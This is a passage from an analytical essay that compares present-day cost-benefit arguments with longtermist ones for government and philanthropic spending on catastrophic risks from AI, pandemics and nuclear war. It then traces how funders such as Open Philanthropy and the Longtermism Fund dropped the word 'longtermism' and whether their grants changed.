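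The forum post's estimate is more optimistic because it also counts the smaller disasters. Using $7 million per life and a 3% discount rate, it values a 1% cut in the total catastrophic risk up to 2050 at $44 billion for the US government. A $400 billion package would then need to remove about 9% of the risk to justify its cost. With the same values but Shulman and Thornley's risk estimate and a ten-year horizon, the figure is about 2%. The lower forecasts weaken the case for spending but do not refute it.

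The experts and superforecasters disagreed most sharply about AI. The experts thought an AI catastrophe by 2100 was more than five times as likely as the superforecasters did, and extinction from AI about eight times as likely. Skill at predicting ordinary events may not carry over to an unprecedented technology. As a reason for caution, Shulman and Thornley mention that in June 2022 the best AI systems did better on two of four benchmarks than forecasters had thought at all likely ten months earlier. But people who underestimate how fast AI improves may still be right about the risk of catastrophe.

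AI researchers tend to agree with the experts when surveyed. In a survey of more than 2,500 of them, published in 2024, the median estimate of existential risk was 5% or 10%, depending on the question's wording, which is a reason not to treat the answers as measurements. The philosophical case for such estimates is also in dispute, as the 2026 paper *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* shows.

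In a lecture on human extinction (Australian Treasury, 2026), a government minister accepted that expected values are hard to apply when nobody can state the probabilities as an actuary would, but thought that giving up cost-benefit analysis would remove a disciplined way to weigh the loss. Break-even figures help because a finance minister can ask whether a programme is likely to remove 3% or 10% of a risk without first settling exactly how large the risk is.

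### Jones's model of AI risk

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), the economist Charles Jones makes a similar argument about AI alone. He notes that Americans gave up nearly 4% of a year's GDP to limit COVID-19, which had a mortality rate of about 0.3%. Many experts think the danger from AI over the next decade is at least as large. If a life is valued at $10 million, removing a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to the average American, which is more than a year's GDP per person.

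To turn this into a budget, Jones multiplies three numbers. He thinks it plausible that raising spending by 1% would lower the risk by at least 0.01% of its current level, so his first number is 0.01. The second is the risk, 1%. The third is the value of an average American's remaining life, about 180 times what that person consumes in a year. If *s* is the share of GDP that should go to reducing the risk, then

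$$\frac{s}{1-s} = 0.01 \times 0.01 \times 180 = 0.018$$

and *s* is about 1.8%. In Jones's full model, spending can eliminate at most half of the risk, and an entire year's GDP would eliminate half of that half. The best policy is then to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, without placing any value on future generations.

Jones also ran ten million simulations, drawing the risk at random from between 0% and 2% and varying the other inputs. The best budget averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was at least 1% in 65% of the simulations and zero in 33%. These percentages depend on the ranges Jones chose, so they do not mean there is a 65% chance that large spending is justified.

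The risk estimate matters as much here as in Shulman and Thornley's calculation. If Jones halves the risk to 0.5%, the best budget falls to 8.3% of GDP. If he lowers it to 0.1%, the budget falls to zero, because even the first dollar would buy too little safety. By his approximation, spending stops being worthwhile when the risk drops below about a third of 1%. In the same tournament, superforecasters put the chance of extinction from AI by 2050 at 0.03%, far below that threshold, while experts put it at 1.1%, well above it. A government would therefore reach opposite conclusions depending on which group's estimate it used. Jones counts only extinction, however, and including smaller disasters would strengthen the case for spending.

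Gilson puts 1% of American GDP at more than $310 billion a year, while Shulman and Thornley allow about $1 billion a year for AI. The figures differ mainly because Shulman and Thornley list particular projects and estimate their cost, while Jones assumes that money keeps reducing the risk smoothly, however much the government spends. He has no more evidence for that than they have for their 0.1 points, and the assumption would fail if there were too few researchers or promising ideas to fund.

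### Which parts of the package pass?

Shulman and Thornley do not divide the 0.1-point effect among the three threats. Their costs and Ord's estimates are enough to calculate how much each part would have to achieve to pass a cost-benefit test by itself, again at $7 million per life and a 7% discount rate. These figures also extend Shulman and Thornley's calculation.

| Threat | Cost over ten years | Risk in ten years | Share of the risk that spending must remove |
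|---|---|---|---|
| Engineered pandemics | $299.6 billion | 0.30% | 15% |
| Nuclear war | $10 billion | 0.51% | 0.3% |
| AI | $10 billion | 1.05% | 0.15% |

Spending on AI, the most disputed risk, is therefore the easiest to justify. If the danger from AI were a tenth of Ord's estimate, $10 billion of research would still pass the cost-benefit test by removing 1.5% of it. The biological measures are much harder to justify. The tournament's participants put the chance that an engineered pathogen kills over 10% of humanity by 2100 at only 0.8%, or about 0.1% a decade. Even if every such pandemic killed 5 billion people, the measures would have to prevent nearly half of these pandemics to pass.

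Shulman and Thornley put a better argument for the biological measures in a footnote. By one estimate, the total cost of COVID-19 to the United States is $16 trillion. Pandemics that severe have struck about once a century, a risk of about 1% a year. Lowering it to 0.8% would be worth $32 billion a year, slightly more than the measures cost. Shulman and Thornley think a cut of this size "seems easily achievable", which is again a judgement, but the rest of the argument relies on the cost of a past pandemic and the historical frequency of such pandemics. This is the part of their case furthest from longtermism, and a reader who distrusts every forecast of human extinction can accept it.

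Ord, whose risk estimates Shulman and Thornley use, doubted that their calculation would secure enough funding. He argued that a government should judge each part of a programme separately, and that if the whole package only just passes, its least effective parts probably fail. He added that the result does not hold for smaller or poorer countries. Britain has about a fifth of America's population, and he put its value of a statistical life at about £2 million. On those figures, the package would be worth roughly $46 billion to the British government, about a ninth of the cost. Shulman and Thornley answered that their assumptions were deliberately cautious and that countries could share the cost. Sharing would help, but it would give each government a reason to let the others pay.

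### What governments spend now

Shulman and Thornley's claim that the United States is "seriously underspending" also depends on how much it already spends. They cite spending of about $3 billion on biosecurity in 2019 and say that funding for pandemic prevention has not risen much since. Congress dropped $2.7 billion in additional funding when it turned President Biden's Build Back Better bill into the Inflation Reduction Act. Nuclear risk is less neglected. The forum post on the tournament cites $5.2 billion of American spending on reducing nuclear threats in 2008, so the proposed extra $1 billion a year would be a modest addition.

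Some of these figures are now old. The largest item in the package comes from a 2022 Biden administration budget request. Inflation since then matters little, because it raises both the cost of the measures and the value that agencies place on a life. The estimate for AI is more likely to be out of date. Shulman and Thornley say that the world spends less than $100 million a year on reducing catastrophic risk from AI, but they rely on Ord's estimate of $10–50 million for 2020. Jones told Gilson in January 2026 that the right amount was still "way bigger than anything we're spending now". If spending has grown to ten times $100 million, the world now spends $1 billion a year, the amount Shulman and Thornley proposed for the United States alone.

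## Where present-day and long-term priorities come apart

Some writers go further than arguing that present-day interests justify government spending on catastrophic risk. They think anyone who cares about people alive today should already have nearly the same priorities as a longtermist. If they are right, longtermists lose almost nothing by leaving future people out of the argument, and critics who deny that we have reason to create future people are attacking a premise that changes few decisions.

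### Alexander's case for agreement

In April 2022, Scott Alexander argued in *"Long-Termism" vs. "Existential Risk"* that nobody needs a theory about people in the year 30,000 to want to prevent a hostile AI that might kill "you and everyone you know". He cited researcher Ajeya Cotra's forecast of a 10% chance that AI powerful enough to transform society would arrive by 2031 and a 50% chance that it would arrive by 2052. He added that most biosecurity and nuclear projects that longtermists fund address disasters that could happen in the next 10 to 30 years.

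Alexander accepted that the two outlooks can disagree in principle. In his example, we can either rescue 1 billion people from poverty for certain or take a 1% chance of preventing a nuclear war that would kill all 10 billion people. If poverty is a tenth as bad as death, each option is worth 100 million present lives. Someone who counts only people alive today would have no preference, while a longtermist would much rather try to prevent the war. But the example depends on an invented option, the certain rescue of a billion people, and Alexander thought real choices of this kind were rare.

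Alexander also calculated that a one-in-a-million chance of preventing an apocalypse is worth 7,000 lives. Saving that many people would cost about $30 million through the charities recommended by GiveWell, which looks for the cheapest ways to save lives. He doubted that longtermists ever ask for $30 million for so small a chance, because with that much money "you could probably do much better".

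### The donor's threshold

A donor can check this against bednets, which save about 0.025 lives per $100. Reducing the risk of extinction does more good than bednets if

$$\Delta p \times N > 0.025$$

where Δ*p* is the fall in the probability of extinction that $100 brings about and *N* is the number of lives at stake. If *N* is the 8 billion people alive today, $100 must lower the probability by about 3 in a trillion. If *N* is 10<sup>24</sup> future people, a reduction of 2.5 × 10<sup>-26</sup> is enough. The long-term bar is therefore 125 trillion times lower than the present-day bar. Even with only 10<sup>14</sup> future people, it is 12,500 times lower.

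Longtermists would rank a project between the two bars above bednets as a use of money, but someone who counts only people alive today would rank it below them. The table shows how the test applies to Alexander's hypothetical $30 million and to the three projects Greaves and MacAskill use in their case for strong longtermism.

| Project | Fall in the probability of extinction per $100 | Present lives saved per $100 |
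|---|---|---|
| Bednets | None | 0.025 |
| Alexander's $30 million for one in a million | 3.3 × 10<sup>-12</sup> | 0.027 |
| AI safety, on Greaves and MacAskill's cautious estimate | 1 × 10<sup>-12</sup> | 0.008 |
| Stronger healthcare systems against pandemics | 1.8 × 10<sup>-16</sup> | 0.0000015 |
| Detecting large asteroids | 2.8 × 10<sup>-19</sup> | 0.000000002 |

Alexander's example sits almost exactly on the present-day bar because he worked out the sum from the cost of saving lives. Whether the two outlooks agree therefore depends on whether $30 million could do much better, as he says it probably could. With 10<sup>24</sup> future people, all three of Greaves and MacAskill's projects meet the long-term bar but miss the present-day one. The comparison understates the value of healthcare, which also saves people from ordinary epidemics. AI safety misses the present-day bar by a factor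 of only three, so a slightly more optimistic estimate would bring it over.

### Lifland's test

Gregory Lewis had raised the question four years earlier in *The person-affecting value of existential risk reduction* (2018). He considered "person-affecting" views, which broadly count only what happens to people who exist anyway. Such views remove most of the value that longtermists see in preventing extinction, but extinction would still kill 7.6 billion people early. Lewis thought even fairly small reductions in the risk could be highly cost-effective. He knew of no earlier attempt to work out the numbers, so he offered a rough estimate.

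Lifland (2022), in *Prioritizing x-risks may require caring about future people*, compared several causes, again counting only current lives.

| Cause | Main assumption | Cost per life saved, or equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| AI safety | $3 billion over 30 years removes 1% of a 10% risk | $375 |
| Animal welfare | About ten times as effective as global health | $450 |
| Preventing pandemics | About 100 times cheaper than a published estimate | $1,000 |
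| Preventing nuclear war | $25 billion removes 1% of a 40% risk of losing 5 billion people | $1,250 |
| Global health | GiveWell's estimate | $4,500 |

On these estimates, AI safety looks 12 times as good as global health, which seems to support Alexander. But Lifland thought the estimates could easily be wrong by a factor of ten or a hundred, so he treated the causes as roughly equal. The figures don't justify the longtermist view that existential risk matters far more than the alternatives.

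The estimate for pandemics is especially fragile. The paper Lifland used implies a cost of $104,167 per life, 23 times the figure for global health. He instead took the most optimistic value he thought reasonable, because the paper describes its estimate as conservative and the same work would also prevent smaller pandemics. For nuclear war, he said he assumed the risk was as easy to reduce as pandemic risk, but he used a cost ten times higher than his final pandemic figure implies. With the same cost for both, preventing nuclear war would save a life for about $125 and would rank above AI safety.

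Readers raised two further doubts. Lifland applied a century of risk to the present population, although many people alive today would die of other causes before a catastrophe late in the century. Another commenter expected tens of billions of dollars to go to existential risk over the coming decades, and guessed that each extra dollar would then achieve a tenth to a hundredth as much as a dollar from the first billion. For AI safety, this would raise the cost per life from $375 to between $3,750 and $37,500. A donor who cared only about the present could then easily prefer bednets.

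Alexander questioned the exercise in the comments, pointing out that its arithmetic ignores awkward matters such as the animal suffering that human extinction would end. He said he was a longtermist because he thought extinction would be "extra bad, even compared to many billions of deaths". Lifland replied that this reason was missing from the original post. Someone who counts only present lives cannot give that reason, so Alexander's own priorities don't show that the two outlooks agree.

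*Debating myself on whether extra lives lived are as good as deaths prevented*, an essay on the blog Cold Takes, gives a better example of agreement. Its writer would work on risks such as advanced AI even without counting vast numbers of future people, because he considers the risks very large and very neglected. He is less sure he would if the risks were very small. A longtermist can justify the work with a much lower estimate of the risk. One of Alexander's commenters argued that even if the risk from AI over the next 30 years were one in a thousand, AI would still be among the most important problems for a longtermist, but not clearly for someone who discounts the future at 5% a year.

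### Refuges and altruistic willingness to pay

Present-day and long-term priorities differ most clearly over what Shulman and Thornley call pure longtermist goods, such as refuges for survivors, which do little for people alive today but improve humanity's long-term prospects.

Suppose a refuge costs $1 billion and holds 1,000 people, and there is a 1% chance that a catastrophe will kill everyone outside it. The refuge would save ten present lives in expectation, at $100 million each, which is far more than American agencies will pay to save a life. But if the survivors would rebuild and 10<sup>14</sup> people would follow them, the refuge would also make possible a trillion future lives in expectation. If only people alive today count, a disaster that kills everyone is barely worse than one that kills 99% of humanity, but a longtermist may think the last 1% of deaths matter more than all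 the others because they would also prevent future generations from existing.

Some plans for surviving a disaster would help people alive today as well as future generations. For example, some groups work on ways to feed people if smoke or dust blocks the sun, and one commenter on Alexander's post thought this work was highly cost-effective for the present generation too. Emergency food could keep billions of people alive, while a refuge has room for very few.

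An ordinary cost-benefit analysis would reject the refuge, so Shulman and Thornley want governments to include what they call altruistic willingness to pay, the amount citizens would give to uphold their moral commitments. They take the idea from the legal scholars Eric Posner and Cass Sunstein, who argue that people lose something when governments disregard their concern for wilderness, foreigners or future generations. There is some precedent in the US Department of Justice's assessment of a rule on disabled access, which considered what people who don't use wheelchairs would pay to make buildings accessible to those who do. The department noted that even pennies per person would justify the rule.

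If Americans were willing to pay an average of $5 a year for pure longtermist goods, the government could spend

$$\$5 \times 330\ \text{million} = \$1.65\ \text{billion}$$

a year on them. Shulman and Thornley think this would pay for extensive refuges. They want longtermists to persuade citizens to care more about the distant future, and governments to spend whatever citizens are then willing to pay.

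The $5 figure is only an illustration. Shulman and Thornley cite a study as grounds for optimism. In it, 23% of people judged extinction uniquely bad compared with near-extinction. That share rose to 50% when researchers asked them to consider the long-term consequences, and to 77% when researchers told them to suppose that future life would be much better than life today. But respondents didn't have to pay anything when they gave these answers, and they might not agree to a new tax.

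The proposal gives longtermists a democratic way to pay for refuges, but it concedes that citizens would not pay for them out of self-interest, so some must care about future people for those people's own sake. It also limits the influence of strong longtermism, because the budget depends on how much citizens care rather than on how many people might live in the future.

### Nuclear war

Ord's estimates show how the ranking of risks can change. He puts the risk of full-scale nuclear war this century at 5%, but the risk that nuclear war causes an existential catastrophe at only 0.1%, because humanity would probably recover.

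By comparison, he puts the chance of existential catastrophe from AI at 10%. If a nuclear war would kill 5 billion people and an AI catastrophe all 8 billion, the expected deaths are 250 million from nuclear war and 800 million from AI. AI is therefore about three times as serious if we count only present lives, and 100 times as serious if we count only the risk to humanity's long-term potential. A small cost advantage for preventing nuclear war could make it the higher priority on the basis of present lives, but not on the basis of long-term potential.

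Shulman and Thornley expect that, with a fixed budget, a strong longtermist government would move some money from nuclear war to AI and pandemics. But they caution that a nuclear war that humanity survives could still leave it more vulnerable to other dangers, and could worsen the societies that go on to shape the future. Both possibilities make nuclear war more important to a longtermist than it would be if judged by the 0.1% alone.

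### Spending beyond the cost-benefit bar

A strong longtermist would also fund measures that fail an ordinary cost-benefit test. Shulman and Thornley think this extra spending would make little difference, because the most effective measures already pass the test and many of the rest would duplicate their effects.

They illustrate the second point with engineered pathogens. Suppose there is a 10% chance this decade that a pathogen infects more than 1,000 people, and a 10% chance that such an outbreak becomes an existential catastrophe. The total risk is 1%. Safer research would halve the first probability, and a network that detects new pathogens would halve the second. Either measure alone removes 0.5 percentage points of risk. Once the network exists, safer research removes only another 0.25 points.

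Shulman and Thornley conclude that a policy based on cost-benefit analysis would reduce existential risk by "almost as much" as a strong longtermist policy, but they don't quantify the difference. Even a small difference could matter a great deal to a strong longtermist. If the cost-benefit policy left a risk of 0.25% and the longtermist policy left 0.20%, then with 10<sup>14</sup> future people, the difference of 0.05 percentage points would be worth 50 billion expected lives, about six times the present population. Someone who counts those lives in full won't see the two policies as nearly equivalent, which helps explain why Shulman and Thornley ask longtermists to commit to the cheaper, cost-benefit policy.

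Sharing costs between countries would narrow the gap between present-day and long-term priorities, because some programmes that are too expensive for any one country, including some climate policies, would then pass the ordinary test.

### Harms to later generations

So far the disagreements have concerned disasters that would kill people now alive. Other bad outcomes would do most of their harm long after those people are dead. MacAskill, replying to Alexander, described a future in which engineers succeed in making AI do what its owners want, and the owners use it to make bad values permanent. He thought humanity might lose a large share of the future's expected value this way.

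If the owners were tyrants, people alive today would suffer too, and would have their own reasons to resist. But someone who counts only present people's interests gives no weight to the thousands of years of tyranny that might follow. Commenters added that a stable totalitarian regime arising more than a century from now would harm almost nobody alive today.

In 2022, Alexander listed projects that longtermists might favour and others might not, such as trying to improve society's values or achieve small permanent gains in economic growth. He said he rarely saw longtermists working on these except for their nearer-term effects, but MacAskill's "Better Futures" essays have since argued for giving the quality of the future roughly the same priority as survival.

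One commenter noted that present-day and long-term priorities differ even over extinction. Someone who cares only about the present wants the risk to be low during her lifetime, while a longtermist wants it to stay low permanently, because a civilisation that survives this century but dies out in the next never has the vast future the argument relies on. A longtermist might therefore put more money into lasting institutions and less into the most urgent threats.

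### Promoting the means instead of the goal

MacAskill agreed that global catastrophes deserve far more attention even from people who care only about the next 20 years. But he thought any agreement between present-day and long-term priorities was "a very fragile state of affairs" that new evidence or more money could end. He preferred to promote the goal of a good long-term future, because people committed to only one means of achieving it may keep pursuing that means after it stops working, or abandon the cause.

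His examples come from other campaigns. If campaigners tell people to eat less meat for their health, some will replace beef with chicken. Animal advocates would regret this, since it takes many more chickens than cows to produce the same amount of meat. Environmentalists who learned in the 1970s to oppose nuclear power went on opposing it when it could have helped replace fossil fuels.

He saw similar dangers in recruiting people solely through fear of extinction. If AI progress slowed and the immediate danger receded, these recruits would have no reason to move on to the next most important longtermist project. Others might decide that what they could gain from AI, perhaps even a kind of digital immortality, far outweighed the risk, and try to speed up AI development.

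A commenter replied that people who accept longtermism must still make the hard decision whether to believe the arguments about AI. The commenter also wanted people who reject longtermism to feel welcome in AI safety, which is a good reason not to require every recruit to agree about future generations. But it doesn't resolve MacAskill's worry about what recruits will do if their interests diverge from those of future generations.

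### Faster AI for people alive today

Bostrom (2026) showed how present-day and long-term priorities could diverge. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he asks when to launch a superintelligent AI if only the interests of existing people count. He compares the decision to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal disease, because without radical medical progress everyone alive will die anyway.

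In his simplest model, people have 40 years left on average. If the launch succeeds, medicine keeps everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old and raises this to about 1,400 years. If it fails, everyone dies at once. With a probability of failure *x*, launching immediately increases life expectancy when

$$(1-x)\times 1400 > 40$$

or when *x* is below about 97%. The result depends heavily on the promised 1,400 years. If success extended life expectancy only to 60 years, the limit would be 33%.

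These figures compare an immediate launch with no launch at all. Bostrom then lets people wait while researchers make the system safer. Let *p*<sub>0</sub> be the initial risk, *r* the rate at which safety work reduces it, and *m*<sub>0</sub> and *m*<sub>1</sub> the yearly risks of death before and after a successful launch. The delay that maximises life expectancy is

$$t^{*}=\frac{1}{r}\ln\!\left(\frac{p_0\,(m_0+r)}{m_0-m_1}\right)$$

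and if the result is negative, the best choice is to launch at once. Suppose safety work removes 10% of the remaining risk each year. With an initial risk of 5%, there should be no delay. With 20%, the best delay is about eight months, and with 50% it is a little over nine years.

In the middle case, humanity would launch with a 19% chance of killing everyone. Another year of work would cut that chance by almost two percentage points, but on Bostrom's assumptions a slightly larger share of people would die during the wait and miss their chance of a very long life. In his 2003 essay, Bostrom argued that a total utilitarian should accept a delay of over 10 million years to reduce existential risk by one percentage point. A total utilitarian would therefore advise waiting, while someone concerned only with people alive today would advise launching.

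The model probably overstates the harm of waiting. It assumes that 2.5% of people die each year, which fits an average of 40 remaining years only if the risk of death never changes with age. Bostrom's own figure of 170,000 deaths a day is about 0.8% of the world's population a year. Since most people's risk is low until they are old, a short delay would lead to fewer deaths than the model implies, and the best delay would be longer.

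Bostrom also argues that people who value extra years less as their lives get longer should wait somewhat longer, and that the old, the sick and the poor generally have more to gain from an early launch than the young and comfortable. He expects safety research to advance fastest once researchers have the finished system to study. In many of his scenarios, the best policy is therefore "swift to harbor, slow to berth", which means reaching that stage quickly and then pausing for months or a few years before full deployment.

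In *Full speed ahead*, Olle Häggström, the mathematician Torres had quoted in 2021, called the paper an argument for AI accelerationism, a position he finds "abhorrent" in present circumstances. Bostrom's conclusions are more guarded. He says his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy, although he also lists many ways a pause could backfire. In a discussion on the forum LessWrong, he said he would not argue that the person-affecting stance is correct, only that it might form part of a more plausible view. According to a preface to the forum version, he had planned to analyse the question from the standpoint of minimising existential risk as well, but left this for future work that "might never get done".

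The paper therefore supports and even strengthens MacAskill's warning, though it does not show that Bostrom himself has changed sides. MacAskill had imagined people who favour faster AI because they think the danger is small. On Bostrom's assumptions, people who care only about the present could favour it even while believing the danger is substantial.

Present-day and long-term priorities conflict far more over some policies than others. Shulman and Thornley's proposed spending on AI safety research does not require anyone to delay AI, and a lower risk at launch benefits both present and future people. The conflict arises over a long pause in AI development, which would deprive present people of years of possible medical progress but take almost nothing from a vast future.

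In *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, Binder (2021) found that developers who care only about their own survival should accept riskier gambles than would be rational for humanity. Sharing safety techniques with them may therefore not always reduce existential risk. Suppose a developer will launch a system once the risk falls below 30%, and it is now 40%. A new technique that lowers the risk to 25% makes the system safer, but also leads the developer to launch immediately instead of waiting for further improvements.

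## How funders and AI safety groups dropped the word "longtermism"

From 2023, some longtermist organisations began to name their work after the dangers it addresses rather than the future they hoped to protect. This was roughly what MacAskill had advised against, promoting the means instead of the goal. Their staff might have stopped believing that the far future matters so much, or kept the belief but found that the word "longtermism" put people off. They might also have come to expect dangerous AI so soon that a word about the distant future described their work badly.

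An organisation's grants can help show which of these explanations applies to it. If it no longer believes in longtermism, it should cut projects that help only future generations. If it only dislikes the word, it should keep funding the same things. If it expects powerful AI soon, it should move money towards AI, whatever it thinks about the far future.

| Date | Old name | New name |
|---|---|---|
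| 2021 | Open Philanthropy's "near-termist" work | Global Health and Wellbeing |
| 2023 | Open Philanthropy's Longtermism portfolio | Global Catastrophic Risks |
| November 2023 | Longtermism Fund | Emerging Challenges Fund |
| By March 2024 | Effective Altruism Community Growth (Longtermism) | Global Catastrophic Risks Capacity Building |
| October 2025 | Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence | Navigating Transformative AI |
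| November 2025 | Open Philanthropy | Coefficient Giving |
| August 2026 | Long-Term Future Fund (closed) | Transformative AI Fund (its successor) |

### Open Philanthropy

Open Philanthropy, the largest funder of effective altruist organisations, mainly advised Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, on giving away their money. The first label it dropped was "near-termist", which covered its work on global health, scientific research and farm animals. Open Philanthropy explained in 2021 that the word wrongly implied this work was done without regard for future generations. The new name, "Global Health and Wellbeing", also described what its staff were trying to achieve.

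The other half of the organisation, which worked on AI and pandemics, was still "longtermist". Its staff judged a grant by roughly how much it raised the probability of "a very long-lasting, positive future". Their colleagues in health and wellbeing asked how much a grant improved people's health or wellbeing worldwide, and generally expected to recognise results within about ten years. Some key premises behind the longtermist grants might not become clear for decades.

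Alexander Berger, the chief executive, still referred to "our Longtermism portfolio" in *Our Progress in 2022 and Plans For 2023*, published on 10 May 2023. In March 2024, he reported in a footnote to *Our Progress in 2023 and Plans for 2024* that the portfolio had been renamed "Global Catastrophic Risks" because AI risk and biological risk "aren't only 'long-term' issues". By writing "only", Berger added a reason for the work without withdrawing the old one.

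The programme that recruits people to this work dropped both "effective altruism" and "longtermism" from its name at the same time. By its own count, it has made more than 1,270 grants worth over $440 million. Open Philanthropy said the programme focused on risks that "could endanger billions of people", which would matter to anyone alive today, but the same description also referred to "protecting the future of human civilization".

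Berger also wrote in the 2024 review that many of Open Philanthropy's programmes had little to do with effective altruism, and that he would like "a little more independence from a community and brand" that the organisation could not control. He did not mention longtermism there, but the old programme name had linked it to effective altruism.

The two changes of 2025 had other causes. Open Philanthropy wrote in its *AI Program Update* (2025) that some people had mistaken it for an opponent of AI, or of technological progress in general. It chose the name "Navigating Transformative AI" to correct that mistake and to leave room for projects that help people gain the largest benefits from AI. It said it was not leaving any area of grantmaking or changing how it evaluates grants, and that the vast majority of the work it funds still aims to prevent catastrophes.

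A month later Open Philanthropy became Coefficient Giving. Its director of communications explained in *The Story Behind Our New Name* (2025) that outsiders confused it with better-known organisations and thought it was the same as Good Ventures, Tuna and Moskovitz's own foundation, although it had begun working with many other donors. "Open" had also referred partly to the organisation's unusual transparency. Staff had published notes from nearly every conversation with an expert, for example, but they gave up that level of transparency as the organisation grew.

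Longtermism is not part of this explanation, and the accounts support the point about donors. Coefficient Giving directed more than $1 billion in 2025. Over $200 million of that came from donors other than Good Ventures, more than twice the previous year's amount. The name change from Open Philanthropy to Coefficient Giving is therefore poor evidence that funders were abandoning longtermism, even though it followed earlier renamings that did remove the word.

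### The Longtermism Fund and the Long-Term Future Fund

Two smaller funds took donations from the public. One was the Longtermism Fund, started in August 2022, the month MacAskill's book came out, by Longview Philanthropy, which advises major donors, and Giving What We Can, which recommends charities. *Announcing the Longtermism Fund* offered it to "donors looking to support longtermist work". Giving What We Can's *Longtermism Fund* (2023), a report on the fund's second round of grants, says it supported projects that reduced catastrophic risks and projects that promoted or improved "key longtermist ideas".

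The fund became the Emerging Challenges Fund in November 2023. At the same time, Giving What We Can stopped managing the fund's communications so that it could judge Longview's grants more impartially before recommending the fund. This gave Longview a good reason to write its own reports, but it didn't require a new name. Giving What We Can wrote in its evaluation that the transition was not "a material change to the fund's grantmaking".

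The Emerging Challenges Fund kept its longtermist purpose for at least a year after dropping its longtermist name. In November 2024, Giving What We Can still told donors on its *Emerging Challenges Fund* page that the fund "works to safeguard the long-term future". By February 2026, it was introducing the fund as addressing "global security risks from emerging technologies". The later summary alone would have given donors no reason to think of future generations.

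Longview is now closing the fund, which has had more than 2,000 donors and granted over $3.5 million. Longview explains on the *Emerging Challenges Fund* page that a public fund covering several causes needs sustained attention, and that its own strength is advising major donors.

The Long-Term Future Fund closed in August 2026, having made more than 820 grants worth just under $35 million since 2017. Its managers wanted to work on other projects, and some of the grants they liked best had created legal difficulties for the Centre for Effective Altruism, which housed the fund. *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund*, a manager's announcement of the closure, also argues for retiring the name because the fund's reputation rested on particular people's judgement and a new team ought to earn its own.

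The successor has a narrower purpose than the old fund, which had a "broadly longtermist" remit but had focused mostly on AI risk for several years. According to *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund*, the new team will support work on pathogens and nuclear weapons only where AI is involved, because it sees fewer opportunities in those fields and has little expertise in them. It will also consider funding work on the possible sentience of digital minds and projects to help the future flourish, but expects to make few such grants.

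The old managers did not disown longtermism when they left. They had about $3.7 million to spend, and they set aside roughly three-quarters of it for existing applicants and "longtermist projects" and used the rest to start the new fund.

### 80,000 Hours turns to AI

80,000 Hours, the careers adviser, changed its work more than its label. In *We’re shifting our strategic approach to focus more on AGI* (2025), it announced that it would concentrate on artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can match people at most intellectual work. It had ranked AI as the most pressing problem since 2016, but its staff now thought AGI could plausibly arrive by 2030, much sooner than most of them would have predicted five years earlier. They also believed that people could influence AGI most easily before laws and norms were in place.

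In practice, 80,000 Hours would do little or no research on careers unrelated to AI, and readers could expect no new articles on them for the foreseeable future. It would keep its old articles online and continue to advertise jobs unrelated to AI, but hold them to a higher standard than before. It planned to cover biosecurity where the subject overlaps with AI.

80,000 Hours denied that its values had changed. It still described its goal as doing the most good for others "over the long term", and included concern for future generations among the ideas that could help people prepare for powerful AI. A longtermist who came to expect AGI within a few years would behave the same way, so we need not assume that the staff had lost interest in the far future.

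In early 2026 the organisation replaced "AGI by 2030" with "AGI within the next decade". It now thinks AGI is more likely to arrive between 2030 and 2035 than before 2030, though it gives neither period more than a 50% chance. Its strategy did not change. A delay of a few years makes the work slightly less urgent, but the expected date is still well within the careers of the people it advises.

### Did the grants change?

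The Longtermism Fund made few enough grants to compare one by one. The first two columns below show the last two rounds before the fund changed its name, as described in Giving What We Can's *Longtermism Fund* (2022) and its 2023 successor. The last column comes from the Emerging Challenges Fund's *2024 Report*.

| Purpose | December 2022 | August 2023 | 2024, under the new name |
|---|---|---|---|
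| AI | $70,000 | $330,000 | $733,000 |
| Pathogens | $60,000 | $180,000 | None separately |
| Nuclear weapons and deterrence | $15,000 | $52,000 | $210,000 |
| Policy advice, government staffing and US–China dialogue | None | None | $350,000 |
| General longtermist research | $30,000 | None | None |
| Total | $175,000 | $562,000 | $1,293,000 |

AI received 54% of the money in the two earlier rounds and 57% in 2024. The 2024 figure would be higher if it included part of a $150,000 grant to the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, which advises on both AI and biosecurity. The Council on Strategic Risks received money for work on nuclear weapons in 2022 and for promoting non-nuclear deterrence in 2024.

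The type of AI work did change. In 2023 the fund paid for research at Harvard University into how AI models work, and for a group that tests models for dangerous abilities. In 2024 all the money in the AI row went to six European civil society organisations as emergency support for their work on the EU's AI Act. Either kind of project could appeal to a longtermist or to someone worried only about people alive today. Since one item makes up more than half of the 2024 total, the shift may reflect a single opportunity more than a new strategy.

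The only explicitly longtermist grant was the $30,000 for the General Longtermism Team at Rethink Priorities, a research organisation. It made up 17% of the first round. The second round included nothing similar, although the fund still had "longtermism" in its name and its remit still included promoting longtermist ideas. The fund's spending on these ideas, already small, therefore stopped before it dropped the word.

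This comparison supports Giving What We Can's assurance that the renaming did not materially change the grants. It is weaker evidence about what the managers believed. Their other grants before the renaming went to work on AI, pandemics and nuclear war, and none paid for a refuge or another pure longtermist good, so the managers could have stopped believing in longtermism without having an obvious grant to cut.

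After adopting the new label, Open Philanthropy planned to roughly double its spending on reducing catastrophic risks over the next few years if staff could find good enough projects, Berger reported. These grants had increased more than sevenfold between 2019 and 2022. One reason for the planned increase was the collapse of FTX. Open Philanthropy had expected FTX's charitable fund to give tens of billions of dollars to the same causes.

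Berger assumed, as Greaves and Tarsney do in their model, that doubling the funding for a cause halves the value of the next dollar. The loss of FTX's money cut expected future funding by more than half, so each remaining dollar should achieve more than twice as much. Berger's other reasons were the fall in Open Philanthropy's own assets and the growing importance of AI. None of his reasons concerns how much future people count. He also described a stricter standard of cost-effectiveness for these grants, but did not suggest that staff had replaced the longtermist measure of benefit they used in 2021.

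Some individual grants combine the old purpose with the new heading. Open Philanthropy's *Max Henderson Career Transition* records $145,833 for someone moving into work "intended to improve the long-run future of humanity", and is listed under global catastrophic risks. Open Philanthropy may have approved the grant earlier and changed only the heading, but it evidently thought that a grant justified by the long-run future belonged there.

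Open Philanthropy also continued to fund Longview, with about $4 million in grants dated December 2023 and $15.2 million in October 2024. Its *Longview Philanthropy* page describes the first sum as support for people "focused on global catastrophic risk reduction". A month after the second award, Longview's public fund was still described to donors as existing to safeguard the long-term future.

### Whose lives do public warnings mention?

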